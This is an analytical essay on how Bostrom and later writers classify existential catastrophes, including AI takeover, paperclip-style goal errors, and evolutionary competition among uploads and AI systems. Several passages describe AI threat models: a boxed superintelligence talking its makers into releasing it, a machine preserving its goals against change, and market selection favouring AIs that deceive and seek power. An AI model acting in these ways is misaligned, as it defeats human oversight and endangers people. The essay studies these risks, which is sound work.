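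| What happens to people | Machine does not count as posthuman | Machine counts as posthuman |
|---|---|---|
| They all die in a sudden disaster | Bang | Shriek |
| They survive but never become posthuman | Crunch | Shriek |

The bottom row is Bostrom's, and the top left cell is his calculating machine. Applying the footnote's reasoning to that machine as well gives the top right cell.

Bostrom does not say what would make a superintelligence too limited to count as posthumanity. If a superintelligence is by definition far better than humans at practically everything, the limit cannot be one of ability. It might be a lack of consciousness, which was Leslie's worry about computers replacing humanity. It might also be that the superintelligence is a single machine. Bostrom defines posthumanity as a *society* of enhanced beings that we might one day become, and a single machine is neither a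 society nor something most people hope to become. On that stricter reading, the machine would never count as posthumanity, and the scenario would remain a bang, as Bostrom classified it.

If machines could count as Earth-originating intelligent life, the 2002 definition has an awkward consequence. Machines that killed everybody and then lived lives as rich and varied as any posthuman could would not have caused an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life would have survived with its potential intact. Some of the AI researchers whom Leslie described might have accepted this, but anyone who thinks that a desirable future must include the people now alive would call the outcome a shriek.

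The same event, happening at the same speed, can be a bang or a shriek depending on one's view of the moral status of machines. Counting the AI entries under each heading therefore tells us little about how suddenly Bostrom expected an AI catastrophe to happen. He classes takeovers by an upload and by a small group of owners as shrieks, yet he describes both as requiring a sudden gain in intelligence.

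### Robot armies and fast breeders

In a footnote, Bostrom considered a conventional war between humans and a population of robots roughly as capable as themselves. He thought the chance that it would exterminate humans was extremely small. He described the idea as common in the mass media and named Kevin Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997) as a book that defended it. He gave no reason for dismissing it, but it lacks the vast gap in intelligence that makes his own takeover scenarios dangerous. Elsewhere in the paper, he discussed the bias towards futures that make good stories, and one of his examples was human heroes beating off an invasion of robot warriors.

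The footnote belongs to the catch-all entry for shrieks, which is an odd place for a scenario of extermination. The scenario would fit there if the victorious robots counted as a narrow form of posthumanity, but Bostrom may have just needed somewhere to put it.

The whimper could happen even if every machine worked exactly as its makers intended and none took over the world. Human evolution is slow because a human generation lasts at least about fifteen years, whereas uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources. They could also foresee some of the pressures on them and modify themselves at once, before competitors overtook them. If a machine mind took a day to produce a revised copy of itself, its lineage would go through nearly 5,500 generations in one fifteen-year human generation. Bostrom feared that competition among such minds would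 eliminate activities that people value but that give no competitive advantage.

### Why superintelligence should come before nanotechnology

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance, but governments and researchers could still influence the order in which technologies arrived. He called the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones "differential technological development".

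"Existential Risks" argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology. Superintelligence was dangerous, but people would have to face its dangers sooner or later. If it came first, it would speed up all work on nanotechnology and so shorten the period between the first destructive replicators and an adequate defence against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

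The argument is easier to check in symbols. Let *s* be the probability that superintelligence ruins the future, *n* the probability that nanotechnology does so if people face it alone, and *m* the probability that it does so if a superintelligence is there to help. The chance of surviving both is then

- (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) if superintelligence comes first
- (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*) if nanotechnology comes first.

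Because (1 − *s*) appears in both lines, superintelligence should come first whenever *m* is smaller than *n*, however dangerous superintelligence is. For illustration, if *s* is 20 per cent, *n* is 10 per cent and *m* is 1 per cent, the chance of survival is about 79 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 72 per cent if it comes second.

This assumes that *s* is the same in both cases, which is the weak point. If superintelligence came later, researchers would have longer to work out how to give it safe goals. In the example, nanotechnology should come first if the extra time would bring *s* below 12 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.88 is again about 0.79. Bostrom's claim that people must face superintelligence "at some point no matter what" doesn't imply that the risk is the same size whenever they face it.

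Bostrom allows one possible exception. If it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading people rather than by building an AI, nanotechnology might have to come first, because it would make uploading much easier. He does not discuss how this fits with his list of shrieks, whose first entry is an upload that takes over.

In the appendix to Bostrom's paper, a friendly superintelligence has another protective role. It could serve as the singleton that prevents a whimper in which competition erodes what people value. But the same power to hold the whole world to one policy could also produce a shriek, by making the policy of a selfish upload or a small group of owners permanent. Which outcome results depends on the machine's goals.

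### Paperclips and false utopias

A superintelligence's goals are the main subject of a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). The paper also defines superintelligence, which Bostrom's 2002 paper had not done, and the definition covers wisdom and social skills as well as science. The chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community did not qualify either, because it was too loosely integrated to be an intellect and one cannot hold a conversation with it.

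Bostrom thought that getting from the technology of 2003 to human-level AI would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the second step might take days rather than years. The first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival. Even if its makers confined it to an isolated computer and communicated with it only by text, it might persuade them to let it out. He cited what he called preliminary experimental evidence for this, a 2002 web page by Yudkowsky about his "AI Box Experiment".

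Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might have any goal at all, including making as many paperclips as possible. It would also tend to keep whatever goal it had. If its top goal is X, and it expects that changing its top goal to Y would make X less likely, then it has a reason not to change. This is reassuring if X is friendliness towards people, but disastrous if X is making paperclips. If the argument holds and the machine really is unrivalled, the catastrophe may become irreversible when the machine gains its power, before it has made any paperclips.

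Bostrom's 2003 paper does not use the four class names, but most of its dangers fit them fairly easily. The paperclip maker turns the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into factories. This is the same kind of case as the calculating machine, with a different product, so it is a bang on the ordinary reading. A superintelligence that serves only its creators, or the people who commissioned it, is the kind of shriek that involves a small group. The remaining danger is a "false utopia", which might look desirable today but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. This too is most naturally a shriek, since a machine carries out a faulty plan and the result is a narrow world. It would be closer to a whimper if a broad posthuman civilization came first and then gradually lost those things.

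Bostrom leaves the whimper out of his 2003 paper. He repeats that artificial minds are easy to copy and could soon exist in great numbers, but he does not go on to warn about competition, and he adds that it might be more efficient to concentrate computing power in a single mind. A reader who knew only this paper would think the danger lay entirely in one machine's goals. His advice on timing is much the same as before. He recommends building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but does not say how much speed people should give up for care.

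### Two ways to fail at building a friendly AI

Yudkowsky presented his own account to a wider academic audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The chapter had circulated as a draft since 2006. Yudkowsky announced it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, his name for AI with reliably benevolent goals, and asked people to link to it instead of his earlier work. His account of the danger agrees closely with Bostrom's, which is unsurprising because Bostrom had cited that earlier work in both of his papers.

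Yudkowsky (2006) opened the draft by warning that the greatest danger of AI was that people would decide too early that they understood it. He was as critical of confident optimism as of confident pessimism. He named the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a powerful intelligence will do something, such as create a utopia or cause extinction, merely because it could.

He also explained why programmers can't make a superintelligence safe by approving its actions in advance. Anyone who wants a program to play chess better than they do can't program in the moves, because the program would then play no better than its author. They have to program a search for winning moves, so they can't predict exactly which moves it will find. They can still specify the question that the search has to answer. A mistake in the goal is so dangerous because it may produce plans that nobody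 foresaw or could have checked beforehand.

Yudkowsky divided the possible mistakes into two kinds. One is philosophical failure, in which the programmers choose the wrong target, so that even a machine that works as they intended does no good. His example is a programmer who believes in communism and builds it directly into an AI. People usually favour a political system because they expect it to make life better, and they may be wrong. If the system itself is the machine's goal, evidence that it makes people miserable gives the machine no reason to abandon it. This is a political example of the error Bostrom described in 2002, treating a means as an end. The likely result is a shriek, or a crunch if the system kept people from ever becoming posthuman.

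In a technical failure, the machine does not work as its programmers think, although the goal they intended may be sound. This often happens because they tested it in conditions unlike those in which it later operates. Yudkowsky's example is a proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to make the result the basic motive of a superintelligence. A machine trained on smiling faces might rate a microscopic picture of a smile as highly as a happy person and fill the galaxy with such pictures, which would be a bang even though its designers wanted happy people.

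Neither example is a whimper, and both involve a single machine with enough power to impose its goal. Yudkowsky recognised that this assumption affects which strategies make sense. He distinguished local strategies, which need only a concentrated effort by some people, from majoritarian strategies, which need most people to cooperate. He usually found local strategies more plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than changing global politics. A majoritarian strategy makes sense for AI if the first system cannot cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of friendly systems can protect people from a few unfriendly ones.

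In such a world, one programming error would be much less likely to cause a bang or a shriek. But there would be many machine minds with no single agent in charge, and Bostrom's whimper could begin under those conditions.

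## How value could erode through competition: the evolutionary whimper

In an appendix to "Existential Risks", Bostrom describes in eleven steps how competition might eliminate what people value from a posthuman civilization, even if nobody in it wanted that. He calls the steps "a suggestive narrative" and says they are not a rigorous proof. Some are claims about evolution and technology, some are about economics, and some depend on a view of what is worth having. The table summarizes the steps, and the labels in its last column are not Bostrom's.

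| Step | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution need not lead to more complex life. Our own history is weak evidence that it does, because only its successes can look back on it | Empirical |
| 2 | Humans seem not to be evolving only because evolution takes many generations | Empirical |
| 3 | Human generations are long | Empirical |
| 4 | Uploads and machine minds could copy and redesign themselves almost at once, so they could evolve much faster | Empirical (a forecast) |
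| 5 | What we value may not be what pays, and agents who spend resources on unproductive "hobbies" will be at a disadvantage | Economic and evaluative |
| 6 | A type can fall behind others while keeping what it has, or it can lose what it has and die out | A distinction |
| 7 | If property rights hold almost perfectly, the hobbyists only fall behind, which may or may not amount to a whimper | Economic and evaluative |
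| 8 | If property rights do not hold, the hobbyists may die out | Economic |
| 9 | The only remedy may be to make selection favour the hobbyists, for instance by taxing everyone else | Economic |
| 10 | This fails if some societies refuse to take part, so it may require a singleton | Economic |
| 11 | A singleton could be diverse, but nobody knows whether one will form. If none does, and evolution does not favour what we value, a whimper may follow | Empirical and evaluative |

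Steps 1 to 4 show only that evolution could become fast. If the activities people value were also the most productive ones, faster evolution would spread them sooner. Step 5 makes the argument pessimistic by combining an economic guess with a moral judgement. The guess is that art, friendship, play and the like will use more resources than they bring in. Play was presumably adaptive for our ancestors, or it would not have evolved, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that the activities that succeed in the future will be ones we would now value, or that they will involve consciousness at all. The judgement is that a world without art, friendship and play would be much worse. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might not mind the end of art if the workers who replaced the artists enjoyed their work.

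### Minds without consciousness and work without play

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), which had circulated as a draft since May 2001, gives the argument in full. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that because evolution has produced consciousness, language and reason, we can trust it to continue in the same direction. He replies that evolution's past success may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, anyone able to think about the matter would still be living on one of the others. Even if progress up to now was inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue. He thinks the evidence does not justify great confidence either way, and he does not predict that progress will stop.

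In his first scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", people upload themselves and make many copies. Neuroscientists and engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work better together and so earn more. An upload finds it cheaper to buy arithmetic than to do its own, and then outsources language and eventually even the management of its personal life. Some uploads prefer to keep their abilities, much as some people like to knit their own cardigans, but these uploads are less efficient and lose out over time.

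The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare matters. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to corporations and states, which are highly complex but valued by most people only for what they do for human beings. In his view, a conscious mind matters just as much if it runs on silicon, so he has no objection to machines replacing biological humans. The catastrophe would be replacement by machines that were unable to benefit from the society's wealth.

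Much depends on whether minds would split into separate modules in this way. Economists who study why firms do some jobs themselves and pay outsiders for others point partly to the costs of dealing with outsiders. Similarly, if a language module worked well only with the executive module it had developed alongside, minds of roughly human scope might remain the most efficient kind. Bostrom cites this literature and accepts the possibility, but he sees no compelling reason to expect it. Human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy their parts or send large amounts of data directly to another brain.

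In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", consciousness remains, but the activities that people enjoy for their own sake disappear. The fittest workers spend their lives in "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Value would be lost because their experiences would contain so little.

Bostrom takes both scenarios seriously because present conditions are unusual. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and two things now slow population growth. Most people do not try to have as many descendants as they can, and humans reproduce slowly even when they try. Culture alone could change the first. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, whose women averaged nine children. Uploading would remove the second limit, because a copy is an adult immediately, and he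 thinks an upload population could double in days or less.

Suppose that an economy doubles every year, which would be very fast by present standards, while its upload population doubles every week. After ten weeks the economy is 14 per cent larger and the population is 1,024 times as large, so average income has fallen to about a nine-hundredth of its starting level. No welfare programme could guarantee every copy a decent income. The population growth would stop when incomes fell to subsistence, as the economist Thomas Malthus had feared for human workers. An agent at subsistence has no income to spare, so an expensive hobby may leave it unable to stay alive.

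A more hopeful possibility is that evolution would lead future minds to keep wit, music and dancing as ways of showing off. Animals do many things that look useless but advertise their qualities. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of its tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health, and human wit, music and dancing may have evolved partly for similar reasons. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that future minds would keep them. Much display serves to attract mates, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. Advanced minds might also have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources, just as a bank today asks for account statements and takes little notice of a Rolex. And some displays are worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, held ceremonies where they competed by destroying their own wealth.

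### An illustration: the price of a 10 per cent hobby

Neither of Bostrom's texts quantifies the disadvantage, so the following example is only an illustration of how his two senses of losing a competition differ.

Two groups start with equal wealth. The first reinvests everything it earns and grows at rate *g*. The second spends a fraction *h* of its earnings on things it values for their own sake, so it grows at (1 − *h*)*g*. After time *t*, the second group's wealth as a proportion of the first's is

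exp((1 − *h*)*gt*) / exp(*gt*) = exp(−*hgt*).

If *h* is 10 per cent and *g* is 5 per cent a year, this ratio halves about every 139 years (ln 2 / 0.005). If wealth doubles every year instead, the ratio halves every ten years.

| Years at 5% growth | Years if wealth doubles yearly | First group's wealth | Second group's wealth | Second group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
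| 139 | 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 33% |
| 277 | 20 | 1.05 million | 262,000 | 20% |
| 416 | 30 | 1.07 billion | 134 million | 11% |

The two columns of years describe the same race at different speeds. With a 10 per cent hobby, the ratio halves each time the leader has doubled its wealth ten times, however long that takes. Steps 2 to 4 of the appendix matter here. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that the human economy now doubles about every fifteen years. He thinks past changes in the rate suggest that it might double every two weeks at some point this century. At that speed, the ratio would halve every twenty weeks.

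The second group gets richer in every row, so it has lost nothing it owned. Whether its falling share is a disaster depends on how the rest could otherwise have been used. Bostrom thinks the outcome would still be terrible, because the other agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. But he notes that agents without valuable lives of their own can be useful. Robots that are not conscious might own most of the wealth and still leave everyone else better off, if they made the total large enough. For example, a group that owns a tenth of an economy that has grown twentyfold has twice as much as if it owned all of the original economy.

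The growth in the table is exponential, so it cannot go on indefinitely. Bostrom points out in a footnote that even a civilization expanding in every direction at the speed of light gains resources only at a polynomial rate. If the table's growth continued for ten halvings, the second group would be 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, times as rich as when it started. Long before that, the two groups would be competing for a fixed stock of resources. The second group's share at the end of the growth period would then determine how much of the future it got, provided property rights held. Otherwise, it could lose even that share.

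### Taxing the winners

In the example, a 10 per cent tax on the first group's growth would remove the gap even if the government gave the proceeds to neither group, because both would then grow at 0.9*g*. If it gave the proceeds to the second group, a 5 per cent tax would be enough at the start, while the groups are equal, because both would grow at 0.95*g*. Bostrom proposes a policy of this sort. He prefers taxing outsourcing to banning it because outsourcing would be the best way to do many jobs, and under a tax, society could keep it for the jobs where it brings the largest gains.

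Bostrom gives three reasons why hobbies might need subsidies. An economist might otherwise expect people to pay for the hobbies they value, just as they pay for parties and holidays today without a tax on investment to encourage them. The first reason is that powerful agents without hobbies might rob the others, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. The second is that the hobbyists' values might change over the ages, through learning, reproduction or the addition of new abilities. The third is a free-rider problem. A million people may all want worthwhile lives to exist in the far future, but each knows that his or her own contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

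Preventing purely competitive agents from arising would not work either. Computers can check copies for errors so thoroughly that random mutation practically disappears, but new character types could still emerge from learning or from unexpected combinations of modules. The original population would also already contain some purely competitive agents. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive now would, given the chance, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

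The tax works only if somebody imposes it everywhere. Suppose one country taxes growth by 10 per cent and spends the money on hobbies, while its neighbour does not. The first country grows at 0.9*g* and the second at *g*, so the formula that applied to groups within a country now applies to countries. Bostrom argues that evolutionary selection would "reemerge at a higher level" unless no higher level existed, as in what he calls a singleton, a world with nobody outside it. He adds that countries which foresaw the outcome might abandon their hobbies at once, so the damage could come long before any rival overtook them.

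Bostrom's singleton could be modest. It might be a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that included ways to enforce it, and it could leave most of its inhabitants' lives alone. He also imagines one emerging from a general war over resources, with both kinds of agent fighting on both sides. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some hobbyists would end up in the winning one with their safety guaranteed. The winners would then be a singleton anyway, so he would rather create one without the war.

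### What a singleton might do instead

A singleton has no rivals to punish it for being inefficient, so it can protect hobbies. It also has none to punish it for being cruel or stupid, so it could bring about a crunch or a shriek instead. Bostrom concedes at the end of his 2004 paper that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. He treats which policies make sense now as a separate question.

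In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi draws on the economist Bryan Caplan to develop this objection. Totalitarian states have had to keep up with freer ones, and their rulers could see that other ways of life existed. A global regime would face neither pressure, so it could stagnate safely, and Caplan suspects that stagnation would make it more stable. Assadi also mentions a less sinister worry from the economist Robin Hanson, that firms, legal systems and software all seem to decay with age and a world government without competitors might do the same.

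If a whimper and a permanent tyranny would be equally bad, a singleton is worth creating only if it is less likely to become a tyranny than competition is to end in a whimper. Nobody has a good estimate of either probability, but the comparison favours a weak singleton, with power to tax or forbid only the most dangerous kinds of competition, over a strong one. However, a weak singleton may be unable to stop anyone determined to leave.

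Assadi names two possible alternatives to world government. Independent powers could cooperate closely, or a community could have defensive technology so good that it can ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had similar protection for thousands of years after farmers had taken over the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. To make cooperation work, states might deposit large sums with a third party as security for their promises, or jointly build robots to enforce a treaty. Each side would then have to trust machines its opponent had helped to build.

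Assadi calls a future that competition shapes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen an "evolutionary future". His historical model is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win when the two fought over it. No one decided that humanity should farm. Unlike Bostrom's whimper, an evolutionary future is not bad by definition, so Assadi can discuss how likely it is without first settling what is valuable. If all three protections failed, he finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid one, which gives

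P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence),

where each probability assumes that the earlier protections have failed and that humanity has not already died out or lost power to uncontrolled AI. Someone who put each of the three at 20 per cent would get a minimum of 0.8 per cent. To dismiss the possibility, one has to be very confident that at least one of the three protections will exist, and Assadi thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule an evolutionary future out. The step from there to an existential catastrophe needs a further argument about how good an unchosen future would be, and he leaves that open.

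### The race to the stars

It might be possible to regulate competition on one planet. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers what happens when competition moves into space. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites this as a related kind of whimper. In Hanson's model, colonists send out "seeds" that travel to an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and launch seeds of their own. Whoever reaches an oasis first gets it, because a claim to a place seems hard to enforce against travellers approaching it at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

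Suppose a colony launches *N* seeds, and colonists must launch *A* seeds for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds *G* = *N*/*A* new ones, if it finds empty oases. Hanson shows that *G* must be 1 at the very front of the wave, even though there is plenty of room there. If ten seeds out of every thousand survived, some colonists could leave their oasis a little earlier, or fly a little farther between stops, and still have descendants. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until colonists at the front have given up all their surplus for speed and only one seed survives from each launch.

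Colonists at such a front cannot devote any resources to hobbies. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched, since colonists in a hurry have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and gas. Alien colonists might already have passed through our part of the galaxy and left these behind, along with a few places like the solar system. The wave would therefore consume less than the paper's title suggests. A slower wave could follow and live on what remained, which Hanson identifies as a serious gap in his analysis.

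The model assumes that nobody can catch a colonist who breaks the rules. In an email to Wei Dai, whom the paper thanks for comments, Hanson explained that an agreement to respect property would only slow the colonists down, so anyone who ignored it would get ahead of the wave, and the resources needed to catch them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Ten years later, in his account of the frontier, Hanson argued that coordination can work only while the region around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, because it can then send richer and better-equipped ships after any deserters. This supports Bostrom's view that choices in the near future could decide the outcome, although the period Hanson describes is near the beginning of interstellar travel.

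How strongly selection acts also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a later study of how fast a civilization could settle the universe, contrasts Hanson's short hops between stars with a model of very long journeys. In that model, a few generations cover the same distance, so competition has less time to change anyone's strategy. A slightly wasteful group that lost 0.1 per cent of its share in each generation would keep 99 per cent of its original share after ten generations but less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000.

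Hanson does not share Bostrom's judgement of the result. He thinks that colonists on the frontier would lead hard lives, like most wild animals and most humans before modern times, but could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in them. He says he is neither praising nor condemning this future. Nor does he predict that competition will consume everything; he gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He also thinks that regions behind the frontier could be lively. If colonists occasionally left a tiny fraction of their resources at an oasis for people who wanted to stay, selection would act only weakly against this, and the people who stayed could later fill the empty oases nearby.

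### Postponing the hobbies

A stronger reply, which Assadi traces to the researcher Carl Shulman in 2012, is that spreading valuable lives through space takes hardly more resources than spreading at all. People who care about such lives don't have to create them during the race. They can reinvest everything, keeping *h* from the earlier example at zero, and expand as fast as their most ruthless competitors. They can then turn to their real aims when nothing is left to claim.

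Their only lasting handicap is that every probe must carry an instruction to do something worthwhile later. A probe already needs an enormous store of information to navigate and build factories, so one more instruction adds almost nothing. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. The race eventually ends, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. If it never ended, even this small handicap would be decisive. On the growth formula, a group that spends 10 per cent of its earnings falls to about a thousandth of its rival's wealth while the rival doubles 100 times. Over the same period, a group with a handicap of one part in a billion falls behind by less than one part in ten million.

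This largely refutes the idea that competition in space must select against good values. It is a weaker answer to the rest of Bostrom's argument, because the colonists must still want the same things after billions of years of behaving as if they wanted only to expand. Error-correcting codes can keep an instruction intact, but Bostrom was more worried about changes that come from learning and from new abilities. He suggests that an upload could leave a trusted copy of itself with the authority to reverse any change the original would not have approved, but the copy would then have to keep its own values for just as long.

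Patient colonists must also be able to keep what they claim. Hanson expects this to be fairly easy, because defending a settled oasis would take far fewer resources than invading it, though long-range weapons might still destroy it. Conditions are less favourable in a crowded economy within one solar system, where competitors always remain within range of each other and it never becomes safe to relax. The reply is therefore more convincing about galaxies than about the economy in which uploads or AI systems would first compete.

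### Selection among AI systems

In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI without relying on uploads or starships. Natural selection requires only that things vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy what succeeds. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that take over human jobs, deceive people and gain power. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that does not. He proposes countering these pressures by giving AI agents better motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

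The losers in this version are ordinary humans rather than the posthumans with hobbies in Bostrom's version. If people survived but lost their influence in this way before anyone had become posthuman, and never regained it, the result would be a crunch under the 2002 definitions, even though Bostrom described the process for a whimper. Later writers called such a process gradual disempowerment.

In "The Selfish Machine?" (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks that AI systems will not necessarily become selfish even if they meet the minimum conditions for natural selection. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders chose which dogs had puppies, and often chose the gentle ones. Customers and developers might likewise prefer obedient AI systems, in which case even a fiercely competitive market would select for obedience.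 Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped human control and reproduced by themselves could be very dangerous.

The comparison with dogs works as long as the breeders are free to choose. A company that would prefer a gentler system may still buy the more aggressive one if its competitors are doing so. This is Bostrom's point about countries and taxes again, because selection now acts on the firms that buy the machines, rather than on the machines themselves. Breeding can therefore fail to protect people even if every breeder knows what they are doing.

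AI might also end the competition. Assadi observes that AI systems need not age or die, could store complicated values with very few errors, and could be reset if their goals began to drift. A civilization that put such systems in charge of enforcing its rules might keep its values unchanged for as long as it liked. Some writers also expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could prove that they would keep a promise by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this. He argues that if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than we learn about a person from a brain scan, and that technology could help deception as much as honesty.

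## Later schemes: sorting by end state or by causal path

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012; published in *Global Policy* in 2013) replaced the four classes of 2002. Bostrom still sorted catastrophes by what becomes of humanity's potential, but he dropped the borrowed names, measured potential in a new way and left speed out of the definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord later offered a simpler division on the same principle. Other researchers, who were more interested in prevention, sorted catastrophes by how they start, how they spread and why people fail to stop them.

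### Potential without posthumanity

The new measure is technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilization could presumably colonize space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. It need not do any of this, but it must be able to develop the technology quickly if it chooses to. A society of unenhanced farmers with that ability could therefore count as mature. This partly answers the complaint that the 2002 scheme was only for transhumanists, because humanity can now fulfil its potential without enhancing people, though not if it forgoes the technology altogether.

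Bostrom also redrew the grid of risks. Scope now has five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting many generations) and pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). Severity has three: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. In a note, he says one could add a "cosmic" scope, for disasters that stop intelligent life from arising elsewhere in the universe, and a "hellish" severity, for conditions much worse than death. He doesn't explore either extension, but the shriek he had called "worse than worthless" would presumably be hellish.

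The new classes are as follows.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization may collapse and never recover (unrecovered collapse), level off far below maturity (plateauing), or keep collapsing and recovering (recurrent collapse).
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". It may never put its technology to good use (unconsummated realization), or it may do so at first but in a way that cannot last (ephemeral realization).
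- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

Any account of unrecovered collapse has to explain why nobody ever rebuilds. Besides lost resources and genetic decline, which he had considered in 2002, Bostrom suggests that somebody might discover an easy way to wreck civilization that humanity could not then unlearn. A plateau might result from the kind of repressive world regime he had already described.

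Recurrent collapse is less plausible. Its cause must be strong enough to bring down civilization everywhere, too weak to kill off the species, and able to recur in every cycle, whatever the survivors have learned. If each rebuilt civilization had a 90 per cent chance of collapsing in the same way, and otherwise either reached maturity or died out, the pattern would have a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty cycles and about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting fifty. Bostrom adds that if many cycles were normal, it would be odd for us to find ourselves in the first.

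### Where the old scenarios went

Bostrom does not say how his new classes correspond to the old ones, but applying the new definitions to the earlier scenarios gives roughly this result.

| Scenario | Class in 2002 | Class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or disease kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction |
| Births fall below deaths until nobody is left | None | Human extinction |
| A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction or unconsummated realization |
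| Resources run out and nobody can rebuild | Crunch | Unrecovered collapse |
| A world government halts progress | Crunch | Plateauing |
| The transition to posthumanity proves too difficult | Crunch | Plateauing, or no catastrophe |
| An upload or a small group takes over the world | Shriek | Unconsummated realization |
| Competition erodes what people value | Whimper | Ephemeral realization |
| Hostile aliens destroy an advanced civilization | Whimper | Subsequent ruination |

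The new scheme closes the gap for slow extinction because its definitions no longer mention speed. Premature extinction counts whether it takes an afternoon or a thousand years. But a stagnant humanity would also die out eventually without reaching maturity, so slow extinction still overlaps with a crunch. Anyone applying the definitions still needs some idea of duration to tell extinction from stagnation.

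The 2002 scheme counted technological arrest as a catastrophe if people never managed to become posthuman, however hard they tried. The later standard, maturity, means getting close to what is feasible. If posthumanity is impossible, people who get as far as possible have reached maturity, and there has been no catastrophe. They are on a plateau only if posthumanity is feasible and they give up halfway.

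The old worry about delay also disappears. In 2002 Bostrom wondered whether a smooth transition eighty years away would be a shriek for the people who died before it. He now calls a delay of several million years "brief", because most of the resources humanity could ever use are far away and will take billions of years to reach. He argues that even someone who cares only about particular people should look at the long run, since people in a mature civilization could live for as long as their resources lasted. That may be true, but it doesn't help the people who died before maturity arrived, who were the reason for his original question.

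For AI, the important change is in how the scheme classifies a machine that kills everybody. By "humanity" Bostrom still means Earth-originating intelligent life, and he explains that "intelligent" can mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. In another note he says that a sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines would already be technologically mature. His example of unconsummated realization is a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence. Together, these remarks imply that if a superintelligence killed every human being, the result could be a flawed realization rather than "human extinction" in his sense.

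As in 2002, the classification depends largely on whether the machine counts as life. If it does, a week-long massacre and a thousand-year replacement of people by machines could fall in the same subclass.

### Why the whimper became two classes

Bostrom describes an ephemeral realization as "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness". A civilization starts well, but the way it reached maturity has left it unstable. It might split into competing factions after missing what was perhaps its last and best chance to form a singleton. War between the factions, or preparation for wars that never came, could then waste its resources. Machine intelligences might compete in ways that erode what people value, or colonists might burn up resources in Hanson's race to the stars. Bostrom thinks endless war is less likely, because a treaty or a conquest would probably end the fighting at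 some point.

In subsequent ruination, the civilization starts out sound but is later ruined, most likely by hostile aliens or, if we live in a simulation, by whoever is running it. In 2002 Bostrom put competition and aliens in the same class because both would take a long time to destroy an advanced civilization. The newer definitions separate them by whether the decline was built into the starting conditions.

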